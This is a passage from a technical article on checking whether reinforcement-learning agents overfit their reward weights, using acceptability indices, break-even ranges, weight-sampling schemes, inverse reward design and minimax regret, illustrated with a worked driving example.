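| Agent B | 25.3% | 74.7% | 0% |
| Reference policy | 0% | 1.8% | 98.2% |

B looks better here than it does if we count only first places, because it never comes last, whereas A occasionally does worse than the reference policy. A cautious designer might choose B for that reason alone.

A drawback of using first places to test for overfitting is that they depend on which other agents are in the comparison. If someone enters a near-copy of A, the two split A's first places, and A's index might drop to 37 percent even though A compares with B exactly as before. The share of draws won avoids this by comparing two agents at a time. Decision analysts call it the pairwise winning index, which *Inducing a probability distribution in Stochastic Multicriteria Acceptability Analysis* (2023) credits to 2006 work by Leskinen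 and colleagues. Tervonen's *SMAA pair-wise winning indices* documents a software function that computes it the same way, as the share of samples in which one option ranks above the other.

Two other outputs of the method are useful here. The central weight vector is the average of the weights under which an option comes first. At ±50%, it is (1.11, 0.49, 0.19) for A and (0.67, 0.54, 0.23) for B. The designer can then judge whether a weight of 0.67 on progress would have been acceptable. If so, B's wins count. The confidence factor is the probability that an option comes first under its own central weights, given the uncertainty in the measurements. Here the measurements are the component totals, so a tester can account for their uncertainty by drawing them at random as well, from a distribution that matches their standard errors and correlations. In the lift study, Tervonen jointly modelled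 measurements from a building simulator because they were highly correlated and treating them as independent would have biased the results.

Tervonen also warns that the scaling of the criteria affects the indices. When nothing is known about preferences, the method by default draws weights uniformly from all non-negative weights that add up to 1. Under that distribution, A comes first in 19 percent of draws, B in 64 percent and the reference policy in 17 percent. If close calls are instead counted in tens, so that A's total is −0.6 rather than −6, A comes first in 53 percent and B in 16 percent. The driving is identical, but the same weight now penalizes each close call one tenth as much. Ranges set as percentages of the nominal weights avoid this problem, because changing the unit changes the nominal weight to match.

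### Expected utility

Researchers in multi-objective reinforcement learning train agents for users whose weights they do not know in advance. They usually produce a set of policies and let each user pick one. To compare such sets, Zintgraf, Kanters and colleagues (2015), in *Quality Assessment of MORL Algorithms*, proposed measuring the expected utility, along with a worst-case measure. For a set S of policies and a weighted sum of totals, it is

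EU(S) = E[ max over π in S of w · ψ(π) ]

The maximum is inside the average, so in each draw the user learns the weights before choosing the best policy in the set. *Sample-Efficient Multi-Objective Learning via Generalized Policy Improvement Prioritization* (2023) uses this linear form to compare algorithms. *Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning Based on Decomposition* (2023) gives it for weight vectors spread uniformly over the possible weightings.

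An agent under test is a set of one, so the maximum has no effect and the expected utility is the agent's mean score, which does not reveal overfitting. For A alone, the expected utility is 6.8 at every range.

The measure becomes informative when the set has two members. For A and B together, it is 6.801 at ±20% and 6.888 at ±50%. The increase over 6.8 is the average gain from keeping B in reserve and switching to it whenever the weights favour it. This gain equals the share of draws that A loses times its average margin of loss in those draws, or 25.3 percent times 0.35 at ±50%. An increase near zero means that the choice of weights matters little when choosing between these two agents. Like the share of wins, the measure depends on the distribution of the draws, and the *Practical Guide* cautions that expected utility needs a good prior over users' preferences to be meaningful.

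### Caps, vetoes and products

This method assumes that the reward is a plain weighted sum, but many rewards are not. The process reward in GRACE-DS starts as a weighted sum, and Tsymbalov and colleagues then subtract penalties of up to 60 percent of that sum. The result cannot fall below a small floor, except that a critical error, such as using the hidden answers, sets the reward for that step to zero.

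Averages are not enough to score such a reward. Suppose one step has a weighted sum of 0.8 and a penalty of 0.1, and another has a weighted sum of 0.2 and a penalty of 0.5. The first earns 0.7. In the second, the cap limits the penalty to 0.12, so the step earns 0.08. The average reward is 0.39. Subtracting the average penalty of 0.3 from the average sum of 0.5 gives 0.2, about half the correct figure.

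Vetoes cause the same problem. Suppose the driving reward scores any run with more than eight close calls as zero. An agent with six close calls in every run never triggers the veto, while an agent that alternates between none and twelve triggers it half the time, yet both have an average total of −6. Multiplying components also causes the problem. If progress and comfort are 10 and 0 in one run and 0 and 10 in the next, their product is zero both times, but the product of their averages is 25.

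Whether the tester can preserve the identity depends on where the non-linear part applies. In *It's a matter of timescale*, Mertens, Alegre and colleagues (2026) distinguish between applying it at each step, over a whole run, and to the average over many runs. The three agree when the formula is linear but can favour different policies when it is not. For collisions, the non-linear part applies at each step, because the risk of injury rises steeply with the force of impact, and many light bumps do not add up to one hard crash. The designer can compute the non-linear quantity at each step and add it to the list as another component with its own weight. A rule about long-run averages, such as a limit on the mean number of close calls, is also easy to handle, since it applies directly to the component totals.

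Mertens and colleagues point out that successor features cannot in general represent rules about whole runs, because after the components have been summed over time, only weighted sums of them are available. This is an obstacle for training, but a tester with complete records can still score each run against such a rule, for example by giving a 1 to every run with more than eight close calls. The tester then averages the scores over the runs and weights the average like any other component.

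An extra component cannot handle a weight inside the non-linear part of the formula. In GRACE-DS, the cap on penalties is 60 percent of the weighted sum, so changing the weight on code quality also changes how much of a penalty counts. The tester must then reapply the whole formula to the records for every draw, run by run, or step by step if the cap applies at each step. For 500 runs and 1,000 draws, that means computing 500,000 run scores per agent, which takes more arithmetic but no new simulation. The mean score over the draws may also differ from the score under the mean weights, so an agent's average lead can shrink or grow as the range of weights widens.

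## Choosing how far and in what way the weights vary

In the driving example, agent A loses to agent B in about a quarter of the draws when the weights vary by ±50 percent and in a few at ±20 percent, but it wins every draw at ±10 percent. The choice of range can therefore change the conclusion, so it needs as much justification as the choice of nominal weights.

### The break-even range

A's lead over B, 2w₁ − w₂ − 5w₃, is smallest in the corner with the lowest weight on progress and the highest on both penalties. If the nominal weights of 1, 0.5 and 0.2 can each move by a fraction s, the lead there is

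2(1 − s) − 0.5(1 + s) − 1(1 + s) = 0.5 − 3.5s

This reaches zero at s = 1/7, or about 14 percent. In any narrower band A wins every draw, and in any wider one it loses some. This limit is the break-even range, and for any two agents it equals

break-even range = nominal lead / Σ |nominal weight × difference in totals|

| Comparison | Nominal lead | Break-even range |
|---|---|---|
| A over B | 0.5 | 14% |
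| A over the reference policy | 2.2 | 38% |
| B over the reference policy | 1.7 | 63% |

A beats the reference policy by more than B does, but B's lead survives much larger changes to the weights.

Testers should report the break-even range next to the share of wins. If they report only that A passed at ±10 percent, readers can't tell whether they chose 10 percent after seeing that A would fail at 20. With the break-even range, readers can apply their own idea of a reasonable change.

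Calculating the range is better than searching for it with random draws. At ±15 percent, A loses only about 1 draw in 10,000, so a test with 1,000 draws would include no losses for A about nine times in ten. Any error in the component totals does carry over into the calculation. With 100 runs, the standard error of A's close-call total was 0.5, and moving that total by one standard error changes the break-even range to as little as ±11 percent or as much as ±18 percent, depending on the direction.

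### Percentage bands and logarithmic bands

A percentage band is easy to explain, is unaffected by units and keeps the nominal weights at the centre. Using one assumes that the nominal weights are roughly right and that the designer knows each of them about equally well. Wide bands also allow larger proportional decreases than increases. At ±50 percent a weight can halve but not double, and at ±100 percent it can fall to zero, removing its component from the reward, but can at most double.

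If the designer is unsure even of a weight's order of magnitude, a logarithmic band works better. The tester picks a factor k and multiplies each nominal weight by kᵘ, where u is uniform between −1 and 1. With k = 2, the weight on close calls runs from 0.1 to 0.4 and is as likely to fall below its nominal value of 0.2 as above it. A beats B in about 68 percent of draws with k = 2 and about 49 percent with k = 10.

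Logarithmic bands have long upper tails, which can distort average scores. Suppose only the weight on close calls varies, by a factor of 10 either way. The weight falls below the tie point of 0.3 in 59 percent of the draws, and A wins those. But the average weight is 0.43, and at that weight B leads by 0.65. If the bands for all components span the same factor, the average weights all rise in the same proportion and the distortion disappears.

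*CycleRL* (2026), a study of a self-driving bicycle, used a range of this width. Its sensitivity analysis scaled each of five reward weights from 0.1 to 5 times its nominal value, but it changed only one weight at a time. In the driving example, when only one weight changes, B overtakes A only if the weight on progress falls by 25 percent, the weight on close calls rises by 50 percent or the weight on jerk doubles. A tester who moved one weight at a time by 20 percent would miss that small changes to all three together can put B ahead.

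### Draws from a simplex

Doubling every weight doubles every score without changing the ranking of agents, so only the ratios between weights matter. Researchers therefore often fix the total. For instance, *Near-Minimax Sample Complexity for Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning under Generative Models* (2026) defines a preference as a list of non-negative weights that add up to 1. The set of all such lists is a simplex, which is a triangle when there are three weights.

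The Dirichlet distribution is the usual way to draw weights from a simplex. *End-to-End Differentiable Diffusion Conditioning for Physics-Informed Optimization* (2026) explains its main setting, the concentration parameter α. When α = 1, every weighting is equally likely. Below 1, most draws put nearly all the weight on one component, and above 1, most draws are close to equal weights. *Multi-Objective Exploration and Preference Optimization via Mutual Information* (2026) draws preferences from a Dirichlet distribution to train language models.

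Setting α = 1 suits a tester who knows nothing about the right weights, but a designer who chose nominal weights of 1, 0.5 and 0.2 presumably knows something about them. Giving each component its own α, in proportion to its nominal weight, centres the draws on the nominal ratios. If the three α values add up to 50, the standard deviation is 12 percent of the weight for progress, 22 percent for jerk and 38 percent for close calls. Smaller weights vary more in relative terms, which is reasonable if the designer gave them less thought, but not if they are small only because of the units.

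The units of each reward component strongly affect the results, as the acceptability indices showed when close calls were counted in tens. *End-to-End Differentiable Diffusion Conditioning for Physics-Informed Optimization* also cautions that drawing weights uniformly does not by itself remove differences in scale. One remedy is to multiply each component by its nominal weight before drawing the random weights, so that the nominal weighting is at the centre of the simplex.

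| Range | Draws in which A beats B |
|---|---|
| ±10% | 100% |
| ±20% | 97.9% |
| ±50% | 74.7% |
| Factor of 2 | 68% |
| Factor of 10 | 49% |
| Uniform simplex, components scaled by nominal weights | 53% |
| Uniform simplex, original units | 19% |

Rewards can differ in more than scale without changing how agents rank. A designer can assign any number Φ to each situation and add γΦ(next situation) − Φ(current situation) to the reward at every step. Over a whole run the intermediate terms cancel, leaving only −Φ(first situation), so every agent's score changes by the same amount on average. Designers use this technique, called potential-based shaping, to speed up learning.

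Liu, Summa and colleagues (2026), in *Behavior-Discriminative Reward Shaping for Reward-Robust Reinforcement Learning*, point out that a range based on the distance between rewards can contain many rewards that differ only in ways that don't affect the agent's choices. In their smallest example, an agent chooses once between two actions, each with a reward between 0 and 1, and only the difference between the two rewards affects the choice. They train agents against the worst reward in a range and prove that keeping one reward from each group of equivalent rewards leaves the worst-case value unchanged.

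Drawing two rewards separately when only their difference affects the ranking also skews win counts. If both rewards are drawn uniformly between 0 and 1, they differ by less than 0.5 in three quarters of draws. If the tester instead draws the difference uniformly between −1 and 1, the rewards differ by less than 0.5 in only half of draws. Where possible, a tester should therefore directly draw the quantities that affect the ranking.

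### Signs and components with a weight of zero

Logarithmic bands and percentage bands below 100 percent never change a weight's sign, which is usually right. Nobody who penalises close calls would accept a reward for them, so if an agent does worse under such a reward, that is not evidence of overfitting.

Some components are in the reward only to help the agent learn. *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving* found such learning aids in 13 of 19 publications on driving. One was a penalty for changing lanes, which can discourage a car from moving away from a pedestrian who is behaving unpredictably. If a designer doesn't know whether fewer lane changes are good or bad, the weight's range should include zero and perhaps both positive and negative values. If the component is purely a learning aid, the tester can set its weight to zero in every draw.

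The tester has to choose an absolute range for any weight whose nominal value is zero, because multiplying zero by anything leaves it at zero. With percentage or logarithmic bands, commute time would never enter the merging reward, and political cost would never enter the COVID reward.

The break-even calculation can help with that choice. Suppose fuel is missing from the driving reward, and A burns 3 litres where B burns 2. A's lead of 0.5 disappears once the reward subtracts 0.5 points per litre. Since progress has a weight of 1, the designer has to decide whether saving a litre could be worth half a unit of progress, which is easier than choosing a fuel weight from scratch.

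### Bounds from trade-offs that people state

Weights are exchange rates, so a tester can ask the people affected what rates they would accept. For example, a tester could ask passengers how much progress they would give up to avoid one close call. If the answers run from 0.1 to 0.4 units, those are the bounds for the weight on close calls when progress has a weight of 1. Each person's answers should be kept together, because combining one person's view of jerk with another's view of close calls can produce a weighting that nobody holds.

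The weight on crashes in use can be far from what such answers imply. Suppose a reward gives 1 point per kilometre, subtracts C points per crash and gives nothing to a parked car. A car that crashes once every C kilometres then earns the same as a parked one, so C is the number of kilometres per crash above which driving earns more than staying parked. People can compare that number with real accident rates.

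*Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving* made this comparison for nine published rewards, using a more general method. It considers three trips, one that succeeds, one that crashes halfway and one in which the car stays parked. It then finds the probability of success p at which taking the risk is worth as much as staying parked:

score(parked) = p × score(success) + (1 − p) × score(crash)

Seven of the nine rewards gave the crash a higher score than the parked car. None of the nine required safer driving than a rough estimate for drunk 16- and 17-year-olds in the United States. The strictest would approve of a car that crashed 2,000 times as often as they do. (One of the nine was for a racing video game, where real-world standards don't apply.)

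For a reward like that, varying the weight by ±50 percent or even by a factor of 10 around its nominal value would not reach a weight that the public would accept. Testers can therefore use stated trade-offs to choose the centre of the range as well as its width. Designers have a reason to keep crash penalties low in training, since an agent that still drives badly may respond to a heavy penalty by refusing to move, but a tester scoring a finished agent can use the weight that people want.

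*Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving* acknowledges that people are not very good at scoring whole trips consistently, but they can often tell which of two trips is better. Each such judgement also narrows the range of weights. Someone who watches typical runs by A and B and prefers B's has rejected every weighting that makes 2w₁ − w₂ − 5w₃ positive.

### The written weights as evidence

The ranges so far come from someone's opinion about how wrong the weights might be. Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues (2017), in *Inverse Reward Design*, infer a range from the weights themselves and the environment for which the designer wrote them. They assume that designers tend to write rewards that lead to good behaviour in the training environment, by the standard of what they really want. Let w̃ be the written weights, w* the intended ones and φ̃ the component totals of an agent that optimises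 w̃ in that environment. Then

P(w̃ | w*) ∝ exp(β w* · φ̃)

The number β expresses how good the designer is at choosing rewards. At β = 0 the written weights carry no information, and at a high β the designer almost always picks the best available option. Bayes' rule turns this into a distribution over the intended weights:

P(w* = w | w̃) ∝ P(w) × exp(β w · φ̃) / Z(w)

P(w) is the prior, meaning how plausible w was before anyone saw the written weights. Z(w) is the sum of exp(β w · φ) over all the rewards the designer could have written, where φ holds the totals each would have produced. Dividing by Z(w) prevents the method from favouring weights just because they give every possible behaviour a high score.

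By setting β, the tester decides how far to trust the designer's choice of reward, instead of deciding directly how widely to draw the weights. Suppose the designer could have written three rewards, which would have led to agent A, agent B and the reference policy, and chose the one that led to A. Compare two candidates for the intended weight on close calls, 0.2 and 0.4, with the other weights at their nominal values and both candidates equally plausible beforehand. At β = 1, the designer would choose A's reward with probability 0.58 if the intended weight is 0.2 and 0.35 if it is 0.4, so both remain plausible. At β = 10, the probabilities are 0.99 and 0.007, so 0.4 is almost ruled out.

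The method is most useful for weights that training never tested. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues illustrate this with a robot that crosses a map of dirt and grass to reach a target. The designer's map has no lava, so every weight on lava would have produced the same behaviour, and the written weight is no evidence about the intended one. The distribution for lava therefore stays as wide as the prior. When the map did contain lava, a robot that followed the written reward literally could drive through it. Robots that planned for the worst of several weightings drawn from the distribution largely avoided it. A percentage band would instead keep the weight on lava close to a number the designer never thought about.

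When inverse reward design supplies the ranges for testing, the draws lean towards weights that the agent under test will pass, because the likelihood is highest for weights under which the trained behaviour scores well. In the example with β = 10, A is almost certain to pass. This is fair if the designer watched A drive, compared it with the alternatives and approved. But if the designer wrote the weights and never watched A drive, the test is circular, because the method treats A's behaviour as evidence of what the designer wanted.

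Z(w) also takes a lot of computation, because it requires working out how an agent would behave under every reward the designer might have written. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues approximate it, in one version with a finite sample of rewards. They note that their model treats a designer's mistakes as independent and doesn't cover systematic bias. They also note that the method fails if no weighting in the prior comes close to the true reward. However, the prior doesn't have to consist of weighted sums of the same components. *Active Inverse Reward Design* (2018) requires only that approximate inference be feasible with the prior over true rewards, so a tester can include components that the designer left out.

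More evidence from the designer narrows the distribution. In *Simplifying Reward Design through Divide-and-Conquer* (2018), the designer writes a separate reward for each training environment instead of one that works in all of them. The method treats these rewards as independent evidence about the same intended weights, so it multiplies their likelihoods. For the merging cars, a designer could write one reward for light traffic and another for heavy traffic, and the intended weights would have to explain both.

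### Weights that past data can support

In a hospital, a tester may have only records of past treatment and no simulator. Prasad, Engelhardt and Doshi-Velez (2019), in *Defining Admissible Rewards for High-Confidence Policy Evaluation*, look for reward weights that are usable under those conditions. They let weights be positive or negative and fix the scale by making their absolute values add up to 1. To be admissible, a weighting has to meet two conditions:

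- **Consistency.** The policy that is best under these weights scores about as well as past practice did, within a chosen ratio.
- **Evaluability.** The records allow a reliable estimate of that policy's score. The lower confidence bound must be at least (1 − Δ) times the estimate, where Δ is a threshold the researchers choose.

The second condition can fail because the records show only what happened under the doctors' decisions. To estimate how a different policy would do, the researchers give more influence to records in which the doctors acted as the policy would. If few records match, the estimate depends mostly on a few patients.

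They applied this to deciding when to take intensive-care patients off a ventilator, using data from 6,883 admissions. The reward penalised long ventilation, putting a patient back on the ventilator, and abnormal vital signs while off it. With all the weight on long ventilation, the best policy differed so much from the doctors' that the test records were equivalent to only 2 independent cases. Moving to nearby admissible weights of 0.82, 0.13 and 0.05 raised this to 13.3. With equal weights, the figure was 79.9, and moving to nearby admissible weights raised it to 95.6.

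The admissible weights clustered where the penalty for abnormal vital signs was large, which favours keeping patients on the ventilator. Doctors tend to be cautious about removing it, and Prasad and colleagues warn that the admissible set may reflect this bias. The set also depends on the consistency thresholds. In a small test problem, loose thresholds admitted half of all candidate weightings and a strict one admitted only the weighting used to generate the data.

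A tester with a finished agent can apply the second condition without training a policy for each weighting. The records give an estimate of the agent's component totals, and each draw of weights then has its own standard error. If the error is too large to tell which agent scores higher, the tester should report the draw as undecided, because dropping it would confuse what the data can measure with what patients and doctors want.

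### Rewards that correlate with the proxy

Laidlaw and colleagues define a plausible true reward by its correlation with the proxy. Let R̃ be the proxy reward and R the true reward at a single step. The proxy is r-correlated if r is greater than zero and

r = E[ (R̃ − m̃)/σ̃ × (R − m)/σ ]

Here m̃ and m are the average rewards, and σ̃ and σ are their standard deviations. All averages run over the situations and actions that the reference policy visits, with later steps counting for less because of discounting. The quantity r is the ordinary correlation coefficient, so a value of 1 means that one reward is an increasing linear function of the other.

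Laidlaw and colleagues measure the correlation between the proxy and true rewards in the situations the reference policy visits, because designers usually have ordinary behaviour in mind when they write a reward. Among human drivers, high average speed goes with short commutes, so speed is a sensible proxy. An older approach requires the two rewards to stay within a fixed distance of each other in every situation, but realistic proxies fail this condition. Average speed, for example, fails it when a car parks permanently on the on-ramp.

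The definition doesn't limit how much the proxy and the true reward can differ in situations the reference policy never visits, and it barely limits this in situations the policy rarely visits. Human drivers hardly ever stop indefinitely on an on-ramp, so the proxy can be badly wrong there and still correlate highly with the true reward. This makes the range realistic, because a trained agent may well end up in such situations, but the agent can also score arbitrarily badly under some rewards in the range.

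When both rewards are weighted sums of the same components, the range is a set of weight vectors. Let C be the covariance matrix of the components over the reference policy's visits. The correlation between the nominal weights w̃ and other weights w is

r = w̃ᵀCw / √(w̃ᵀCw̃ × wᵀCw)

A lower r therefore gives a wider range, but even a high r can allow weights that change which agent scores better. Suppose the three driving components are uncorrelated and each has a standard deviation of 1 per step. If the weight on close calls rises from 0.2 to 0.4, the new reward has a correlation of 0.986 with the nominal reward, yet B now beats A. A is certain to keep its lead only if the correlation is above 0.997.

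Close calls are rare among ordinary drivers, so a standard deviation of 0.1 may be more realistic. Raising their weight tenfold, from 0.2 to 2, would then still leave the correlation at 0.987. As with inverse reward design, the range is widest for components that ordinary experience gives little information about. The range also depends on the tester's choice of reference policy, since a more varied policy would visit more situations and constrain more of the weights.

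Liu and colleagues drew 1,000 weight vectors from such a range to score their agents, and they require the correlation to equal r exactly. A range with r = 0.5 therefore excludes the nominal weights, which have a correlation of 1 with themselves. A tester who wants to include everything from the nominal weights down to a correlation of 0.5 should require a correlation of at least 0.5 and say how the draws are spread over that range. Shaping terms are a problem here too, because they can lower the correlation between two rewards that rank every agent in the same order. A correlation range may therefore leave out harmless rewards.

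### Estimating the correlation

In real applications, r is unknown. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that there is no principled way to choose it and suggest estimating it from a sample. The tester records situations and actions from the reference policy, asks someone who can judge them to score each one, and computes the correlation r̂ between those scores and the proxy reward.

Fisher's z-transformation then gives a confidence interval. It converts r̂ to a scale on which the sampling error is roughly normal:

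z = ½ ln( (1 + r̂)/(1 − r̂) ), with a standard error of 1/√(n − 3)

For r̂ = 0.5 and n = 100 labelled pairs, z is 0.549 with a standard error of 0.102. The 95 percent interval for z is 0.350 to 0.748, which converts to correlations between 0.34 and 0.63. Liu and colleagues suggest using the lower end for a cautious range, or both ends as limits.

This calculation assumes that the 100 pairs are independent, but pairs from the same run usually are not. A traffic jam at one step is still there at the next, so labelling both adds little information. If 100 pairs from a few runs give only as much information as 20 independent ones, the interval widens to between 0.07 and 0.77. The tester can avoid this problem by labelling one pair from each of 100 runs, choosing early steps more often to match the discounting. If the tester labels several pairs per run, resampling whole runs gives a more accurate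 interval than resampling single pairs. The formula also works best when both rewards are roughly normally distributed, and a penalty for rare crashes is not.

Some rewards come from a model trained to predict people's ratings. Laidlaw and colleagues prove that if such a model's mean squared error on the reference policy's visits is at most a fraction ε of the true reward's variance, then r is at least 1 − ε. An error of 20 percent of the variance, for example, guarantees a correlation of at least 0.8. The error has to be measured on fresh data, since a model usually fits its training examples better than new ones.

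When no labels are available, Liu and colleagues recommend starting from a moderate value of r, because agents they trained with r around 0.3 or 0.4 held up best over a range of correlations in two of their simulators. This recommendation is for training, and it gives little information about how closely a particular proxy matches what its designer wants. A tester without labels can report results at several values of r, along with the correlation at which the agent first loses its lead. More labels from the reference policy would narrow the interval for r, but to learn about situations that policy never reaches, the tester has to label situations from the agent's own runs.

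## Finding the worst weighting and comparing with the best possible agent

An agent's lowest score across a thousand weightings may come from a weighting that lowers every agent's score, so it isn't necessarily a sign that the agent is flawed. If a draw lowers all three weights in the driving example by 20 percent, agent A's score drops from 6.8 to 5.44. The scores of B and the reference policy also drop by 20 percent, so A's lower score is not evidence against A.

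A high score can mislead in the same way. Within the ±20 percent range, B scores highest, at 8.24, when progress has its largest weight and the two penalties have their smallest. A scores 9.44 under those weights, so B trails A by 1.20, more than under any other weights in the range.

### Regret

Regret corrects for harsh and generous draws by comparing an agent with the best that any policy could do under the same weights:

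regret(π, w) = V*(w) − w · ψ(π)

Here ψ(π) is the policy's list of component totals, and V*(w) is the highest score any policy reaches under w. An agent's maximum regret is its largest regret anywhere in the perturbation range. The minimax-regret rule picks the agent whose maximum regret is smallest.

Minimax regret goes back to the statistician Leonard Savage in 1954. Regan and Boutilier (2009), in *Regret-based Reward Elicitation for Markov Decision Processes*, applied it to problems where the designer knows only that the reward lies in a set. They argue that specifying a reward precisely takes much time and thought, and that finding a near-optimal policy often doesn't require it. Most earlier work on uncertain models used maximin, the worst-case rule, which picks the policy with the highest worst score. Regan and Boutilier consider that rule too conservative. Minimax regret penalizes a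 policy for a weighting only if some other policy would have done better under that weighting.

### Why the worst cases lie at corners

If the range of weights has flat sides, such as a box with a lowest and a highest value for each weight, every weighting in it is a weighted average of the corners. An agent's score is linear in the weights, so its score at any weighting is the same average of its corner scores and can't be lower than the lowest of them.

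V*(w) is the maximum of many linear functions, one for each policy, so it is convex, meaning that its value at an average of points never exceeds the average of its values at those points. Regret is V*(w) minus the agent's own linear score, so it is also convex. Therefore, at least one corner of the range has as much regret as any point inside it.

For a box, a tester can find the lowest score without even listing the corners, by choosing the worse end of the range for each component separately:

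lowest score = Σ min(lowest weight × total, highest weight × total)

When each weight varies by a fraction s around its nominal value, this becomes

lowest score = nominal score − s × Σ |nominal weight × total|

For A at ±20 percent, this gives 6.8 − 0.2 × (10 + 2 + 1.2) = 4.16. The same formula works for the difference between two agents. B can beat A by at most −0.5 + 0.2 × 3.5 = 0.20, where 3.5 is the same sum used to find the break-even range.

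| | Nominal score | Lowest score at ±20% | Maximum regret among these three |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent A | 6.8 | 4.16 | 0.20 |
| Agent B | 6.3 | 4.36 | 1.20 |
| Reference policy | 4.6 | 3.12 | 3.36 |

If the range has further constraints, such as trade-offs passengers have stated, a linear program finds the worst corner. A range defined by correlation with the proxy has a curved edge, so it has no finite list of corners.

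The result of a corner calculation depends heavily on whether the range of weights is reasonable. Each corner of the full simplex puts all the weight on one component, so the lowest corner score is the agent's lowest component total. For A this is −6, the score for a designer who cares only about avoiding close calls and not about getting anywhere. Random draws seldom land near such a corner, but a worst-case calculation always includes it.

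### What each rule assumes about the designer

The worst-case rule favors B, because its 4.36 is higher than A's 4.16, but minimax regret favors A, because its 0.20 is lower than B's 1.20. A designer therefore has to decide which rule to follow.

The worst-case rule suits a designer who needs the score to stay above a fixed threshold whatever the right weights are. If the score must exceed 4.3 points for driving to be worthwhile, only B is safe. But the rule depends on the choice of baseline, as the spread of scores did. If the tester subtracts A's score from every agent's score in each draw, A's worst score becomes 0 and B's becomes −1.20, so the rule now picks A, although each agent's regret is unchanged.

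Minimax regret suits a designer who will be held responsible for not picking a better agent. It assumes that a point lost under one weighting matters as much as a point lost under another, which is doubtful when the weights differ in overall size. B's maximum regret of 1.20 occurs when progress has a weight of 1.2, and A's maximum of 0.20 occurs when it has a weight of 0.8. Rescaling every weighting so that progress has a weight of 1 changes these maximums to 1.00 for B and 0.25 for A. A still has the lower maximum regret, but in other cases rescaling can change which agent does.

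A's win under minimax regret is also weaker evidence than it looks. Beyond the break-even range, the maximum regret is 3.5s − 0.5 for A and 3.5s + 0.5 for B, so A's is always one point lower. With only two agents and a range symmetric around the nominal weights, the rule can never select the agent that trails under those weights. The size of A's maximum regret is more informative than which agent wins. It is above zero, so B outscores A somewhere in the range, but a designer who picks A over B can lose at most 0.20 points.

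Neither rule accounts for how probable each weighting is. A corner of the weight range counts in full even if the designer considers it far less plausible than the centre, so the share of draws won is still worth reporting too.

### Using regret to choose questions

Regan and Boutilier used regret mainly to decide what to ask the person whose preferences the reward should express. Their procedure computes the policy with the smallest maximum regret, asks a question, removes the rewards that the answer rules out, and repeats until the maximum regret is acceptable. A typical question is whether the reward for taking a certain action in a certain situation is at least b. In one of their rules for choosing questions, they pick a reward value that is still very uncertain and that the current policy collects often, then set b at the midpoint of its possible values.

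In the driving example, it might be enough to ask the designer only whether avoiding one close call is worth more than a quarter of a unit of progress. If the answer is no, A does at least as well as B under every remaining weighting in the ±20 percent range. If the answer is yes, A's maximum regret stays at 0.20 while B's falls from 1.20 to 0.32, and choosing between them requires another question.

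In the 2009 experiments, this procedure reduced regret quickly and reached provably optimal policies with very little information about the reward. It also worked much better than choosing questions by the worst-case score. Unlike a low worst-case score, maximum regret puts an upper limit on how much a better-informed choice could gain.

In 2011, Regan and Boutilier ran a larger test in *Robust Online Optimization of Reward-uncertain MDPs*, simulating a system that helps people with dementia through tasks such as washing their hands. At each of 14 steps, the system can wait, give a prompt at one of several levels of intrusiveness, or call a caregiver. The reward has 12 unknown parameters, including the value of finishing and the penalties for delay and for each kind of prompt.

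To keep each regret calculation under a second, the researchers compared the system with fewer than 5 percent of the policies that could be optimal. With this set fixed, the bound on regret stopped falling after about 40 questions, at roughly 18 percent of its initial value. They then gave the program ten seconds between questions to drop policies that the answers had ruled out and add new ones. With these updates, the bound fell to 20 percent of its initial value after about 12 questions, compared with almost 35 for the fixed set, and the program found the optimal policy after about 60 questions, or five per parameter. A companion paper, *Eliciting Additive Reward Functions for Markov Decision Processes*, develops questions and algorithms for rewards that are sums of separate parts, as weighted rewards are.

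A designer's answers may be enough to choose between agents but still leave the weights quite uncertain. *Preference Elicitation for Policy Optimization and Application to Aligning Heart Transplantation* (2026) points out that a small regret bound over one set of policies does not show that the weights have been learned, and generally does not carry over to another set. A designer who has chosen agent A over agent B may therefore have to answer new questions to compare them with agent C.

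### What random draws miss

B beats A in 1 of every 48 draws at ±20 percent, or about 2.1 percent. Twenty independent draws miss all of these cases with probability (47/48)²⁰, which is about 66 percent. In general, if the weightings under which an agent fails have total probability p, then n draws miss all of them with probability

(1 − p)ⁿ

It takes 143 draws to bring that chance down to 5 percent here. Even then, the test is likely to understate the worst loss. A's largest loss in a batch of 143 draws has a median of 0.08. With 1,000 draws the median is 0.14, and with a million it is 0.19. The corner calculation gives the worst loss, 0.20, directly.

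Engineers who test control systems under uncertain conditions use the same formula to set the number of draws. Alamo, Tempo and colleagues (2013), in *Randomized Methods for Design of Uncertain Systems*, restate an earlier result about the worst value found in N draws. With probability at least 1 − δ, conditions worse than that value have a total probability of at most η, provided that

N ≥ ln(1/δ) / ln(1/(1 − η))

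For δ = 0.05 and η = 0.01, this requires 299 draws. The formula applies to any measure of performance, including rewards with caps and vetoes, for which the corner argument may fail. The number of draws doesn't depend on how many weights vary, but the guarantee only limits how often the agent does worse than the sampled worst case, not by how much.

The gap between the worst sampled score and the worst possible score grows with the number of components, because the corners take up a smaller share of the range. The chance that every weight lands in the worst tenth of its interval is 1 in 1,000 for three components and 1 in a million for six. If all k components affect the score equally, the worst corner lies √(3k) standard deviations below the mean score, which is 3 for three components and 6 for twelve. The worst of 1,000 draws is typically about 90 percent of the way from the mean to the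 worst corner with three components, but only about half of the way with twelve.

### Bounding the best possible score

The maximum regrets in the table come from comparing three agents with one another. Regret in the full sense is measured against the best possible policy for each weighting, which may not exist yet.

Suppose the tester trains a new agent, C, on the weights at A's worst corner, which are 0.8 for progress, 0.6 for jerk and 0.24 for close calls. C collects totals of 9, −3.6 and −2.5. At that corner C scores 4.44, B scores 4.36 and A scores 4.16, so the lower bound on A's maximum regret rises from 0.20 to 0.28. Comparing A with a set of existing policies, called a library, always gives a lower bound, because adding a policy can raise the best known score but never reduce it.

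If A really is the best possible agent under the nominal weights, finding an upper bound on the best score at the corner requires no training. The corner weights equal 0.8 times the nominal weights, plus extra penalties of 0.2 on jerk and 0.08 on close calls. No policy scores more than 6.8 under the nominal weights, and extra penalties cannot add points, so no policy scores more than 0.8 × 6.8 = 5.44 at this corner. A's regret there is therefore between 0.28 and 1.28. *Optimistic Linear Support and Successor Features as a Basis for Optimal Policy* (Alegre, Bazzan and da Silva, 2022) computes such bounds with a linear program, using every weighting whose optimal policy is already known.

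To find A's maximum regret exactly, the tester needs the best policy at every corner. A box with three weights has eight corners. Two of them, with all the weights low or all high, are the nominal weights rescaled, so the tester has to train six new agents, and C is the first. With ten weights, the tester would have to train 1,022 new agents.

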